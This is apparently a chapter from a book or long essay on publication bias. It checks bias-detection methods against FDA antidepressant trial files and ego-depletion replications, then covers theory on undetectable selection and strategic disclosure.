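When a meta-analysis and a registered replication disagree, the cause may be selection or a difference between the studies. Drug regulators' files largely remove this ambiguity because they hold the results of the same trials, whether or not journals published them. A company seeking to sell a new drug in the United States must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency receives each protocol before the trial starts, so the company cannot later hide the trial or switch its main outcome. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* adds that regulatory review leaves less room for manipulating the analysis. Statisticians can therefore apply a correction to the published trials alone and compare the result with that from the complete file.

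### What the FDA's files contained

For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues collected the FDA's reviews of 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, contrary to the FDA | Not published |
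|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive. Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as positive. Authors can make a negative trial look positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or presenting a secondary outcome as the main one. According to *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which examined these trials and 31 later ones, nobody could have recognised such trials as negative without the FDA's reviews.

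The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's file, so the published trials overstated the benefit by about a third. The gap is close to the one in the earlier example of 100 studies when researchers withheld every nonsignificant result.

In an update, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published all 15 positive trials as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as negative, six were not published, and two appeared only in a single article that reported a benefit. That article combined the two trials and used a different method to account for dropouts than the main analysis in the FDA's review, which made the result significant. When Turner's team combined the FDA's reported results for the two trials, the effect was 0.10 and not significant (p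 = .27).

The share of negative trials that journals reported as negative rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones, and the overstatement of effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. Turner and colleagues think that trial registration and a change in what researchers consider acceptable probably explain much of the improvement in reporting. Larger trials may also partly explain the smaller overstatement, because selection for significance distorts their results less. The median newer trial had about 440 participants, three times as many as the median older one.

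### The regression correction

*Novel methods to deal with publication biases* (Moreno, Sutton and colleagues, 2009) tests a regression correction on the older trials. Like PEESE, the correction uses the squared standard error. *Using the R-index to detect questionable research practices in SSRI studies* (Shakil and Schimmack) reports the three estimates.

| Data | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
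|---|---|---|
| Published trials, uncorrected | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.45 |
| Published trials, corrected by regression | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.35 |
| Complete FDA file | 0.31 | 0.27 to 0.35 |

The correction removed the whole overstatement and slightly more. This is impressive for a method that used none of the missing trials. Moreno's team had already studied regression corrections in simulations, so they had a reason to choose one besides knowing the right answer.

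The case suits the method. There were about 50 published trials, far more than the ten that Cochrane requires for a test of asymmetry. All compared a drug with a placebo in depressed patients, and their true effects differed little. Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, estimated the standard deviation of the true effects at 0.06 in the FDA's file, compared with more than 0.2 in half of psychological meta-analyses. Selection was severe and closely tied to significance. Small and large trials in the complete file found roughly similar effects, so the asymmetry in the published funnel plot came mostly from selection. An analyst with only the published trials could not have checked that similarity.

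### Other corrections on the same trials

In *Exploring and accounting for publication bias in mental health*, Mavridis and Salanti later applied several methods to both the published trials and the complete file. The complete file is a control, since a good method should find nothing to correct there.

Both Egger's test and the rank test detected the bias well, with p-values of practically zero for the published trials. For the FDA's complete file, the p-values were .10 and .07. Neither is significant at the usual .05 level, but the rank test would have given a false positive at the .1 level that Egger and colleagues used. Contour-enhanced funnel plots pointed to selection as the cause of the asymmetry, because few published trials were in the nonsignificant region, where nearly half of the FDA's trials lay.

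Shakil and Schimmack compared the share of significant results with observed power, using effects they read off Moreno's graphs. In the complete file the two nearly matched, at 53% and 56%. In the journals, 86% of the trials were significant, but their observed power was 73%. With 50 trials, chance would produce a surplus that large about 2% of the time.

The methods agreed much less on the size of the effect.

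| Method | Estimate from published trials | Estimate from complete file |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Copas selection model | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Largest published trials only | 0.34 | – |
| Regression on the squared standard error (Moreno) | 0.29 | – |
| Regression on the standard error (Egger's line) | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Trim-and-fill estimated that 18 trials were missing, not far from the true figure of 23, but it removed only half of the overstatement. It also added eight nonexistent trials to the complete file. The Copas model needs assumptions about how likely trials of different sizes are to be published, so Mavridis and Salanti asked nine psychiatrists, who put the chance at about 40% for a trial with 40 patients per group and 80% for one with 400. The model removed 60% of the overstatement. In the journal data, it estimated a strong correlation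 (0.81) between a trial's result and its chance of publication. In the complete file, the estimated correlation was weaker and not significantly different from zero.

Shakil and Schimmack's estimate of 0.34 comes from the 14 largest published trials. They chose the minimum sample size that maximised Schimmack's replication index, and they already knew the FDA's answer, so this is weaker evidence than a test that fixed the minimum in advance.

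The two regressions are versions of PET and PEESE, yet one gives less than half the effect of the other. Under the usual rule for choosing between them, an analyst would have reported the better one here, the version with the squared standard error, because the estimate from Egger's line, 0.13 (interval 0.03 to 0.24), is significantly above zero. But the lower end of that interval is close to zero. With fewer trials, an analyst using the same rule could easily have reported 0.13, which would have understated the drugs' effect by more than the journals overstated it.

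Egger's line also lowered the estimate for the complete file from 0.31 to 0.20, although no trials were missing. Some of its reduction of the published estimate was therefore probably not due to publication bias.

### One drug at a time

Doctors and regulators usually want to know about a particular drug, but journals had published only about four trials of each. Trinquart and colleagues estimated the effects of all 12 drugs together, using a regression on the standard error and a selection model in which less precise trials were less likely to be published. Both models assume that bias works similarly for every drug, so trials of the other drugs help estimate the bias for a drug with few trials.

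| Drug | Published trials, uncorrected | Regression | Selection model | Complete FDA file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Bupropion | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Sertraline | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Mirtazapine | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Average of all 12 drugs | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The selection model did fairly well overall. Its typical error for a drug was 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the uncorrected estimates. The regression's typical error was 0.15, so it did worse than making no correction.

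Neither model identified which drugs had missing trials. Fluoxetine and bupropion had the same published effect, but journals had published every fluoxetine trial and only a third of the bupropion trials. The selection model lowered fluoxetine's effect by 21% and bupropion's by 15%, but the correct reductions were 6% and 35%. The regression removed almost all of fluoxetine's effect. Because the models assume a common pattern of bias, they make broadly similar corrections to every drug. These corrections are too large when a company published everything and too small when it withheld most of its trials.

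This matters when doctors choose between drugs. In the published data, mirtazapine had a 30% chance of being the most effective of the 12 drugs. The selection model lowered this chance to 22% and the regression lowered it to 16%, but it was 7% in the FDA's data.

The selection model's success also depends partly on its starting assumptions. Before fitting it, Trinquart's team assumed that the most precise trials had about an 80% chance of publication and the least precise about 40%. They acknowledge that such assumptions can outweigh the data when there are few trials. An analyst who assumed much less selection would probably have made a smaller correction.

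### Omissions that gave no warning

Trinquart's team drew a separate funnel plot for each of the 12 drugs, and none showed visibly larger benefits in smaller trials. But the published effect was larger than the FDA's for every drug, and for mirtazapine it was 0.57 against 0.35. This pattern in the funnel plot, which was clear with 50 trials, could not be seen with only four or five.

A reader's letter to the *BMJ*, *Publication bias need not lead to asymmetry in funnel plots*, makes a related complaint about a large 2018 meta-analysis of antidepressants. The letter, whose title quotes the Cochrane Handbook, accuses the meta-analysis of relying entirely on symmetrical funnel plots to rule out publication bias, even though its own text acknowledged a history of such bias in the field. The single-drug plots support the letter's general point, but they do not show that the 2018 estimates were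 wrong.

Vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, is an even clearer example. The company ran seven trials. Journals published the two positive ones, with 468 and 409 participants, and none of the five negative ones. The published effect was 0.28, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's data. Two trials of nearly the same size cannot form a funnel, and it was unremarkable that both were significant. If the true effect were 0.28, they would have about 86% and 81% power, so both would reach significance about 69% of the time. Even with a true effect of 0.16, both would do so about 15% of the time. No test could have reliably detected five missing trials from these two results. Review articles did mention the missing trials, and one called them "astonishingly unfavorable", but it cited the FDA's documents.

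How much the omission matters depends on the question. The negative vilazodone trials mostly tested doses below the 40 mg that the FDA approved. When Turner and colleagues restricted their analysis to clearly approved doses, the overstatement almost disappeared, both for vilazodone and for the newer drugs as a group. But they note that this restriction favours successful results, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials. The two published trials might be enough for a doctor prescribing 40 mg, but they would mislead a researcher asking whether the drug works across a range of doses.

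### What the FDA comparison leaves out

The FDA's file is a better standard than a replication, but it is complete only for trials that companies had to submit. Turner's teams took their data from FDA reviews of approved drugs, so the comparison leaves out drugs that never reached the market and trials that companies or universities ran after approval. A correction could match the file exactly and still miss bias in those trials.

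Both Turner comparisons concern how well the drugs work. Moreno and colleagues warn that their methods may be unsuitable for harms, because a company may want to hide a significant side effect rather than a nonsignificant one. Most corrections assume significant results are the most likely to be reported, so they could move an estimate of harm in the wrong direction.

Antidepressants are also an unusually favourable case for detection. Their effect is modest and the older trials were small, so about half of those trials failed and companies had many results to hide. Mavridis and Salanti note that publication bias was less pronounced for antipsychotic drugs, probably because these outperform placebo by a wider margin. Studies in most other literatures also differ far more in their methods, participants and true effects, and such variation weakened the tests in Renkewitz and Keiner's simulations.

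## What did bias detection establish about ego depletion?

Research on ego depletion offers another way to check bias detection in psychology, which has no equivalent of the FDA's files. In 2013 and 2014, analysts applied bias tests to the published experiments and concluded that the effect might not exist. Groups of laboratories then ran large registered replications.

Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Roy Baumeister, Mark Muraven and their colleagues published the first experiments in 1998. The standard experiment has two tasks. In an example from *Self-reports from behind the scenes*, participants watch an emotional film clip, and researchers ask a randomly chosen half to suppress their emotions. Everyone then does a second task that requires self-control, such as the Stroop task, in which they name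 the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word's meaning. If the theory is right, those who suppressed their emotions should do worse on the second task.

In *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control*, Hagger, Wood and colleagues (2010) combined 198 published tests, with 10,782 participants in total, and estimated an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% interval 0.57 to 0.67). Their fail-safe N was 50,445, and they thought it highly unlikely that enough null results existed to make the effect trivial. But Martin Hagger recalls in *Developing an open science ‘mindset’* that his own laboratory had struggled to replicate the effect before he began the meta-analysis.

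### Reanalysing the same experiments

Evan Carter and Michael McCullough had also failed to produce the effect, and turned to the meta-analysis to help them design a better experiment. They suspected that its estimate was inflated, so in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control* (2014) they applied the test of excess significance, trim-and-fill and PET-PEESE to the same data. They also analysed four groups of experiments separately, divided by what the second task required.

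| Second task | Significant results | Expected from average effect | No correction | Trim-and-fill | PEESE | PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 151 of 198 | 109 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Controlling impulses | 79 of 104 | 64 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.24 |
| Mental effort | 34 of 47 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Social situations | 32 of 33 | 22 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
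| Making choices | 3 of 8 | 2 or 3 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The surplus of significant results is strong evidence of selective reporting. In the full set, chance would produce a surplus this large less than once in 10,000 times, whichever way Carter and McCullough estimated power. Differences between true effects can also create a surplus, but the mental-effort and social groups showed one without detectable heterogeneity. The funnel plots also suggest selection, because they were sparse mainly where results would have been nonsignificant.

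The size of the effect was much less clear. PET's estimate was not significantly above zero in any group, so Carter and McCullough followed the usual rule and preferred it to PEESE's. They concluded that the effect was indistinguishable from zero and predicted that very large experiments would find approximately no effect.

PET and PEESE give different estimates because the literature contained few large experiments. The average experiment had about 27 people per condition, and half had between 17 and 31. The next table shows the effects that the two fitted equations predict for experiments of different sizes.

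| People per condition | PET | PEESE |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 27 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 31 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Unlimited | −0.10 | 0.25 |

The two equations nearly agree over the range where most of the experiments lie, but their estimates differ by 0.35 at a standard error of zero, where each equation gives its bias-corrected effect. Hardly any experiments were close enough to that point to show which equation was right. Trim-and-fill gives a higher estimate than either because the studies it mirrors were mostly small experiments with large effects.

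In 2015 Carter, McCullough and two colleagues published a new meta-analysis that included unpublished work. Their broadest analysis gave an uncorrected effect of 0.43. According to *Ego Depletion in Real-Time*, the effects were indistinguishable from zero after correction. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who had worked on the theory, co-authored a response that applied many statistical methods to this literature. He later wrote that the effect could be "modest, tiny, or nonexistent", depending on the analysis.

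### Objections to the reanalyses

Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2014), in *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as “Too Incredible”*, replied to an earlier version of the reanalysis. They reproduced its results but doubted that researchers had withheld or reworked as many null findings as it implied. The number of experiments this would require supports their doubt. Without p-hacking, only 2.5% of experiments would be significant in the expected direction if the true effect were zero, so 151 successes would require about 6,000 experiments. With a true effect of 0.25 and 27 people per condition, they would require about 1,000, but the 2015 search found 620.

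A true effect near zero is therefore plausible only if p-hacking was common. Carter and McCullough argued this, citing a survey in which psychologists' estimated rates of dropping outcomes, stopping data collection early and excluding data after seeing the results each exceeded 60%. If p-hacking produced a significant result in 30% of experiments, as in the multiverse analysis of registered data, 500 experiments would be enough to produce the published significant results.

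Another objection was that PET-PEESE is unreliable when studies are small and their true effects vary. Carter and McCullough acknowledged that heterogeneity harms the method, so they analysed the groups separately. This reduced the heterogeneity but left fewer studies in each group. The interval for PET's estimate in the social group ran from −0.10 to 0.47, which is compatible with no effect and with a sizeable one. PET also tends to underestimate real effects, as it did in the antidepressant trials that Carter and McCullough cited in the method's favour. When the experiments are small, PET's estimate of a real but modest effect may never reach the significance needed to switch to PEESE.

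Critics also disputed which experiments belonged in the 2015 meta-analysis. Cunningham and Baumeister (2016), in *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, complain that its largest analysis used only 116 of the 620 experiments and only 28 of the 198 tests from 2010. Of the 118 effects, 50 were unpublished, and 32 of those came from ten graduate students' theses. Cunningham and Baumeister regard such work as less careful and fault the meta-analysis for not rating the quality of its studies. Their complaint does not affect the 2014 reanalysis, which used the studies Hagger had chosen. Leaving out unpublished theses would also have removed some of the results least likely to have been subject to selection.

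Their best argument is that 37 of the 49 unpublished results were in the direction the theory predicts, when only about half should be if the true effect were zero. The theses averaged about 42 participants, and a true effect of about 0.2 would produce this proportion in experiments of that size. But the unpublished results that meta-analysts can find may be skewed towards favourable ones, and several came from the same student.

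### The registered replications

In 2016 Hagger and Chatzisarantis, who had defended the effect, published *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* with many co-authors. Three more multi-laboratory tests have followed.

| Test | Laboratories | Participants | First task | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | Finding the letter "e" under complicated rules | 0.04 |
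| Dang, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | Stroop task | 0.10 |
| Vohs, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | Crossing out letters, or writing without certain letters | 0.06 |
| Dang, 2025 | 14 samples | 2,078 | Eye-movement control for 30 to 40 minutes | 0.31 to 0.35 |

Defenders of the theory said that the 2016 replication had not depleted its participants. In a commentary, Dang (2016) pointed out that in the original letter task, people first got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to override the habit. The replication skipped the habit-forming step and kept only the complicated rules. Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, writes that the organisers rejected the procedures he suggested because they wanted something quick that a computer could run. He also argues that most failed replications did not deplete their participants.

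Kathleen Vohs, who had developed the theory with Baumeister, led a replication designed to address such complaints. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), experts on depletion proposed tasks and the participating laboratories rated them. The letter task included the habit-forming step that Dang had found missing. In the registered analysis, the effect was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was around 0.30.

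The registered rules excluded 30% of participants, far more than the team had expected. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and significant. Baumeister says the journal's editor had the authors bury this result in an online supplement, but the article's abstract reports it. Giving priority to the registered analysis was also right.

Vohs's team also measured whether the first task was demanding, which makes the defenders' objection testable. Participants who had to write a story without the letters A and N rated the task 3.09 standard deviations more effortful than those who wrote freely, but the two groups' performance on the second task differed by just 0.01. The separate letter task raised perceived effort by only 0.46, but its estimated effect on the second task was larger, at 0.12, though not significant. If effort causes depletion, we would expect the writing task to have the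 larger effect.

Defenders could answer that fatigue matters more than effort, and that reported fatigue rose by only 0.24. In an exploratory analysis, the effect was larger among people who felt more fatigued. But participants rated their fatigue after finishing the second task, so giving up early or doing badly may have influenced the ratings. In *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, Englert and Bertrams (2021) do not accept the replication as evidence in either direction.

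The defenders' best evidence is *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a task that required them to look away from a target, and were then tested on whether they could hold back a response. The effect was consistent across the 14 samples. Baumeister thinks this should settle the case for ego depletion. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, replies that the long task produced ordinary mental fatigue, which nobody disputed, and that brief tasks still don't reliably produce the effect.

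Finding an effect after a long task does not support the published effect sizes. The first three experiments in the study list for the 2010 meta-analysis, *Ego Depletion and Self-Control*, had initial tasks lasting 10, 8 and 5 minutes. They had 40, 40 and 44 participants and found effects of 0.88, 1.62 and 1.79. It is hard to see how 5 minutes of self-control could have five times the effect of half an hour unless the early results were greatly inflated.

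### Was the forecast informative?

The three replications with short tasks found an average effect of about 0.06, weighted by number of participants. Trim-and-fill's estimate of 0.48 was 0.42 too high. PET's estimate of −0.10 was 0.16 too low and PEESE's estimate of 0.25 was 0.19 too high, so the replication average fell roughly midway between them. Carter and McCullough correctly predicted, two years before the first of these replications appeared, that large experiments would find very little.

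But a much cruder method that ignores the funnel plot would have been as accurate as PET. Dividing 0.62 by three, the average factor of overstatement in Kvarven's 15 comparisons, gives 0.21, which misses by 0.15.

PET-PEESE's finding of no effect was also weak evidence. On those 15 topics, it found no effect in six of the seven where the replication found none, and in four of the eight where the replication found one. That makes such a result only 1.7 times as likely when the replication found no effect as when it found one, which would raise the probability that an effect is absent from 50% to about 63%.

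PET can give a negative estimate even when no results are missing. Vohs and colleagues list the results of all 36 laboratories, so selection cannot have distorted that set. The average effect is 0.06, but PET gives an estimate of −0.32, with an interval from about −0.7 to 0.1. Egger's test gives p = .06, which counts as asymmetry at the .1 level that Carter and McCullough used. The largest laboratories happened to find smaller effects than the others. In other complete sets, chance would push the estimate up as often as down, but a negative estimate from a few dozen small studies still means little. The slope in the 198 published experiments was steeper and far more significant (p < .001), and chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

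The excess-significance test is more informative about selection because it did not find a surplus of significant results in every group of experiments. It found none in the experiments on making choices, which had the largest samples in the meta-analysis, averaging 162 people, and the smallest uncorrected effect, 0.24. The test had little power with only eight experiments, but the pattern is what we would expect if selection had inflated the smaller experiments most. There is also some direct evidence of missing results. Hagger's and McCullough's laboratories had both struggled to produce the effect, and Baumeister writes of his own laboratory's early experiments that "not everything worked".

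To find out whether PET-PEESE can detect when an effect is absent or simply lowers every estimate, researchers would need a comparable literature in which the effect is real. Dang's longer task could provide one if many laboratories published small experiments using it, with the usual selection of results. A good correction should then lower the inflated average to about 0.3, but no further.

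## Can a selector who knows the tests leave no trace?

Tests for selective reporting look for patterns that full reporting would be unlikely to produce, such as a jump in the z-statistics at 1.96. Someone who knows the tests might select results in a way that avoids these patterns. In *When is p-hacking detectable?*, Faridani (2026) works out which kinds of selection leave a trace in the t-curve, the distribution of all reported z-statistics in a literature. His answer does not depend on which test the analyst uses or how many results there are.

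### What an honest t-curve looks like

A study's z-statistic is its true effect, measured in standard errors, plus chance error that follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. If researchers report results regardless of what they find, the t-curve is the distribution of true effects, spread out by this error. For example, if every true effect is zero, the t-curve is a normal curve centred on zero. If half the true effects are zero and half are three standard errors, it is an equal mixture of two normal curves, one centred on zero and the other on three.

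Without selection, a t-curve cannot have a jump or a standard deviation below 1, because sampling error blurs it. But the analyst doesn't know the true effects, so they cannot rule out full reporting from the t-curve alone if some set of true effects could have produced it. Faridani calls selection undetectable if it changes the t-curve into another that full reporting could produce. A test that uses only the z-statistics then cannot flag the literature more often than it would flag a fully reported literature with the same t-curve.

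### Selection that looks like larger effects

Suppose each researcher runs two independent analyses of the same effect and reports the larger z-statistic. The reported z-statistic is the true effect plus the larger of two chance errors, which averages 0.56. Suppose also that the true effects in this literature are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Each reported result is then the sum of one draw from a normal curve (the true effect) and the larger of two other draws (the chance error). An honest literature could contain the same two parts with their roles swapped, so that its true effects are distributed like the larger of two draws and its chance error is the single draw.

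| | Larger of two results reported | Everything reported |
|---|---|---|
| Average true effect, in standard errors | 0 | 0.56 |
| Share of treatments with a negative true effect | 50% | 25% |
| Average reported z-statistic | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Share of results above 1.96 | 14% | 14% |

The two t-curves are identical at every point, so even millions of results would not tell an analyst which literature they came from.

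The same thing can happen with more analyses. Suppose researchers report the largest of *k* z-statistics, and each pair has correlation ρ. The largest is equal to the average of the *k* results plus the gap between the largest and the average. The chance error in the average follows a normal curve with variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*, which is less than 1, while an honest t-curve needs normal blurring with a variance of at least 1. The true effects can make up the difference if their own distribution is already blurred by a normal curve with a large enough variance, *s*². Faridani shows that the selection is undetectable if

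*s*² ≥ (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/*k*)

For two independent analyses, *s*² must be at least 0.5, and this minimum never exceeds 1, however many analyses the researchers run. If the true effects vary less smoothly, the same selection can leave a trace. When every true effect is zero and researchers report the largest of eight independent results, the variance of the t-curve is only 0.37, which is impossible without selective reporting. If the true effects instead follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, this selection leaves no trace.

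This much variation is common. In about half of psychological meta-analyses, the standard deviation of true effects is above 0.15, which is more than one standard error for studies with a standard error of 0.15. Real effects are unlikely to follow the required shape exactly, so some trace may remain, but it could be too faint to find in a literature of ordinary size.

### Two kinds of selection that are always hidden

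Reporting the largest result is undetectable only for some distributions of true effects. Faridani also describes two kinds of selection that are undetectable whatever the distribution.

Researchers could report their estimates honestly but choose the smallest of several possible standard errors. This stretches the t-curve, and extra variation in the true effects would stretch a normal curve in the same way. If no treatment in a literature worked and every researcher reported half the correct standard error, about 33% of results would be significant instead of 5%. The t-curve would match that of an honest literature whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1.7 standard errors. This result applies to two-sided tests and assumes that the choice of standard error is unrelated to the chance error in the estimate. Irsova and colleagues' correction for spurious precision may still help,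 because it also uses sample sizes, which the t-curve leaves out.

The other involves an editor who publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance, given its z-statistic, that its true effect is positive. If the true effects follow a normal curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one standard error, the editor publishes 92% of results with a z-statistic of 1.96, half of those at zero and 8% of those at −1.96. At each z-statistic, the editor publishes as many results as there are results with positive true effects, so the t-curve is the same as if researchers had studied only treatments with positive effects and reported everything. But one third of the published results come from treatments with negative effects. A reader would infer an average true effect of 0.80 standard errors, when the published studies' true effects average 0.40.

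Knowing each study's standard error does not help detect the selection if the editor takes it into account too. Andrews and Kasy prove that estimates and standard errors reveal the selection weights, but they assume that publication depends only on the z-statistic, which is not true here. Replications of the published studies would expose the editor, since they would average 0.40 instead of 0.80.

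To leave no trace at all, an editor would have to know the distribution of true effects and leave each decision to chance. An editor who published everything above a fixed estimate of the true effect would leave a jump in the t-curve. Selection is therefore unlikely to be completely invisible, but the example shows that we cannot use a smooth t-curve to limit how much selection has exaggerated the effects. Faridani notes that analysts can still estimate a minimum share of results affected by selection, using a method by Nikita Kudrin.

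### Selection that reacts to a threshold

Selection that depends on whether a result is significant always leaves a jump in the distribution of reported results at the significance threshold, whatever the true effects, because sampling noise makes the distribution smooth when there is no selection. For example, researchers might try up to eight independent analyses of a treatment that does nothing and report the first significant result, or the last result if none is significant. Reported results just above the threshold would then be about nine times as common as those just below it. A p-curve of the significant results would look the same as without selection, but the full t-curve would show the jump.

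The jump can be very small, though. Faridani considers researchers who report their first result if it is significant, and otherwise run a second analysis and report the larger of the two. If the true effect is 1.96 standard errors, results just above the threshold are 50% more common than results just below. If there is no effect, they are only about 1% more common, and a caliper test would need more than 100,000 results close to the threshold to detect the difference reliably.

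*Detecting p-hacking* (2019), by Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, gives a wider set of signs to look for. Without p-hacking or publication bias, the distribution of p-values should be continuous and should never rise as p increases, whatever the true effects. For results from t-tests, the team also derived limits on how steeply the distribution can fall. When there is a violation, analysts cannot generally distinguish p-hacking from publication bias without further assumptions, according to the same team's *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022).

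### Why small amounts of selection are nearly invisible

Suppose a literature has 10,000 results, about 500 of them with z-statistics between 1.76 and 1.96, and 1% of researchers withhold results in that range. About five results will be missing, but chance alone typically changes the count by about 22. Using more of the t-curve would add data, but a slight dip spread over a wide range could also come from a slightly different mix of true effects.

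Faridani proves a general version of this. If the true effects are spread over a continuous range, a small change in their distribution can closely imitate any small amount of selection. In a large literature of *n* results, if the share of selectively reported results is of the order of 1/√*n*, no test can detect the selection more often than it gives false alarms. That share is 1% for 10,000 results and 10% for 100. The proof is about the limit as literatures grow, so it does not give an exact cutoff for small ones.

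This helps explain why tests had so little power in simulations with varied true effects. A better test cannot solve the problem when there is little selection. The proof does not apply to close replications that all measure one true effect, because variation in true effects cannot explain a distortion there.

### The projection test

Most tests look for one particular sign, such as a jump. Faridani's projection test instead measures how far the reported t-curve is from the nearest honest one. It works as follows:

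1. Summarise the reported z-statistics as a list of averages that together describe the shape of the t-curve, giving most weight to the region around 1.96.
2. Search through the possible distributions of true effects for the one whose blurred curve comes closest to the reported curve.
3. Measure the remaining distance between the two curves.
4. Resample the articles many times to find how large a distance chance could produce.
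5. Conclude that the t-curve is distorted if the distance is larger than chance and rounding could explain.

With enough results, the test will find any kind of selection detectable from the t-curve. No other test is known to have this property.

To allow for rounding, Faridani divides each estimate by the smallest standard error that rounds to the printed one, and drops results whose z-statistics remain uncertain by more than 0.5. He then calculates the largest distance that rounding could create.

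He applied the test to 19,155 results from 641 articles that top economics journals published in 2015 and 2018. The articles used randomised trials or one of three methods for estimating causal effects without a full experiment. The test detected distortion for all four methods (p-values from below .005 to .04), and this held under each of four ways of handling rounding. Even after allowing for chance, the distances were more than ten times what rounding could create. Seven rival tests, including a version of p-curve, detected no distortion once he added random noise to undo the rounding.

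The evidence is strongest for randomised trials and for instrumental variables, a method that uses an outside influence on a treatment to estimate its effect. For the other two methods, the distortion was no longer significant when Faridani stopped concentrating the test on the region around 1.96. He reasonably expects selection there, but those two findings depend on his choice of where to focus the test. The test could also flag a literature in which many z-statistics were invalid and their chance errors did not follow a normal curve. Faridani considers that at least as important to detect as selective reporting.

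He also tested 17,680 outcomes from 5,310 medical trials in Cochrane reviews, each with at least 100 participants. Neither the projection test (p = .99) nor the other tests found distortion. This is evidence that the projection test does not flag every large collection of results. It is weaker evidence that the trials were fully reported, since some selection would leave no trace.

To compare the tests, Faridani repeatedly drew 1,500 trials from the Cochrane data and simulated researchers who switched outcomes. When every trial reported its most significant outcome, the projection test detected the selection in 71% to 78% of runs. When trials switched only if their original outcome was not significant, it detected the selection in about 99%. No other test exceeded 15% in either case. The simulations assumed that every trial selects, and Faridani did not include three newer tests by Kudrin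 that may be more powerful than the others he compared.

### When readers know the selector's motive

A t-curve contains only the results that someone chose to report. Readers may know who chose them and what conclusion that person wanted. Economists have studied what readers can infer in this situation since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published on the question.

Suppose everyone knows that a company has run a trial, whose result is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). The company can withhold the result but cannot falsify it. If readers assumed that silent companies had an average result of 50, any company with a better result would publish it. The silent companies would then average 25, so those with results between 25 and 50 would also do better to publish, and the average would fall to 12.5. This continues until readers treat silence as the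 worst possible result. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom's working paper *Good News and Bad News* (1979) applies the idea to a salesman whose customers assume that anything he withholds about the product is unfavourable.

The argument fails if readers are unsure whether the evidence exists. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it would not harm the business. If some managers have no information, those with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed.

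In the trial example, let *p* be the probability that the company has a result. When a company publishes nothing, readers must average over companies with no result, whose treatments are worth 50 on average, and companies hiding a bad one. A company will publish only if its result is better than this average, so the cutoff is 100 × √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Probability that the company has a result | Results it withholds |
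|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | Below 9 |
| 90% | Below 24 |
| 50% | Below 41 |

If there is even a 1% chance that no result exists, a company can withhold the worst 9% of results. Nine out of ten silent companies are then hiding a result, but readers cannot tell them from the one that has none.

### Hiding part of a large data set

Companies and researchers usually have many observations and can withhold some of them. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) models a sender who wants readers to think well of a product and can drop any part of the data. Readers know that the sender may do this, but not how much data the sender started with.

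Suppose 60% of patients improve on a good drug and 40% on a bad one. A company gives the bad drug to 1,000 patients, and 400 improve. If it leaves out 333 of the 600 who did not, the remaining 667 records look exactly like those of a company that gave the good drug to 667 patients. No test on the 667 records could tell the two companies apart. But a reader who knew that the company had treated 1,000 patients would see that a third of them were missing.

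Gao shows that all attempts to mislead fail if readers know how much data the sender has. The less certain readers are about the amount, the more senders can gain by dropping observations. The senders who gain have a lot of data and a poor product. Honest senders with little data or a good product lose, because readers discount evidence that someone else could have produced by leaving observations out.

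### The best results out of a known number

Readers who know how results were selected can learn more from them than from an equally large random set. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show that this is true when the selected results are the best from a larger number and chance errors follow a normal curve.

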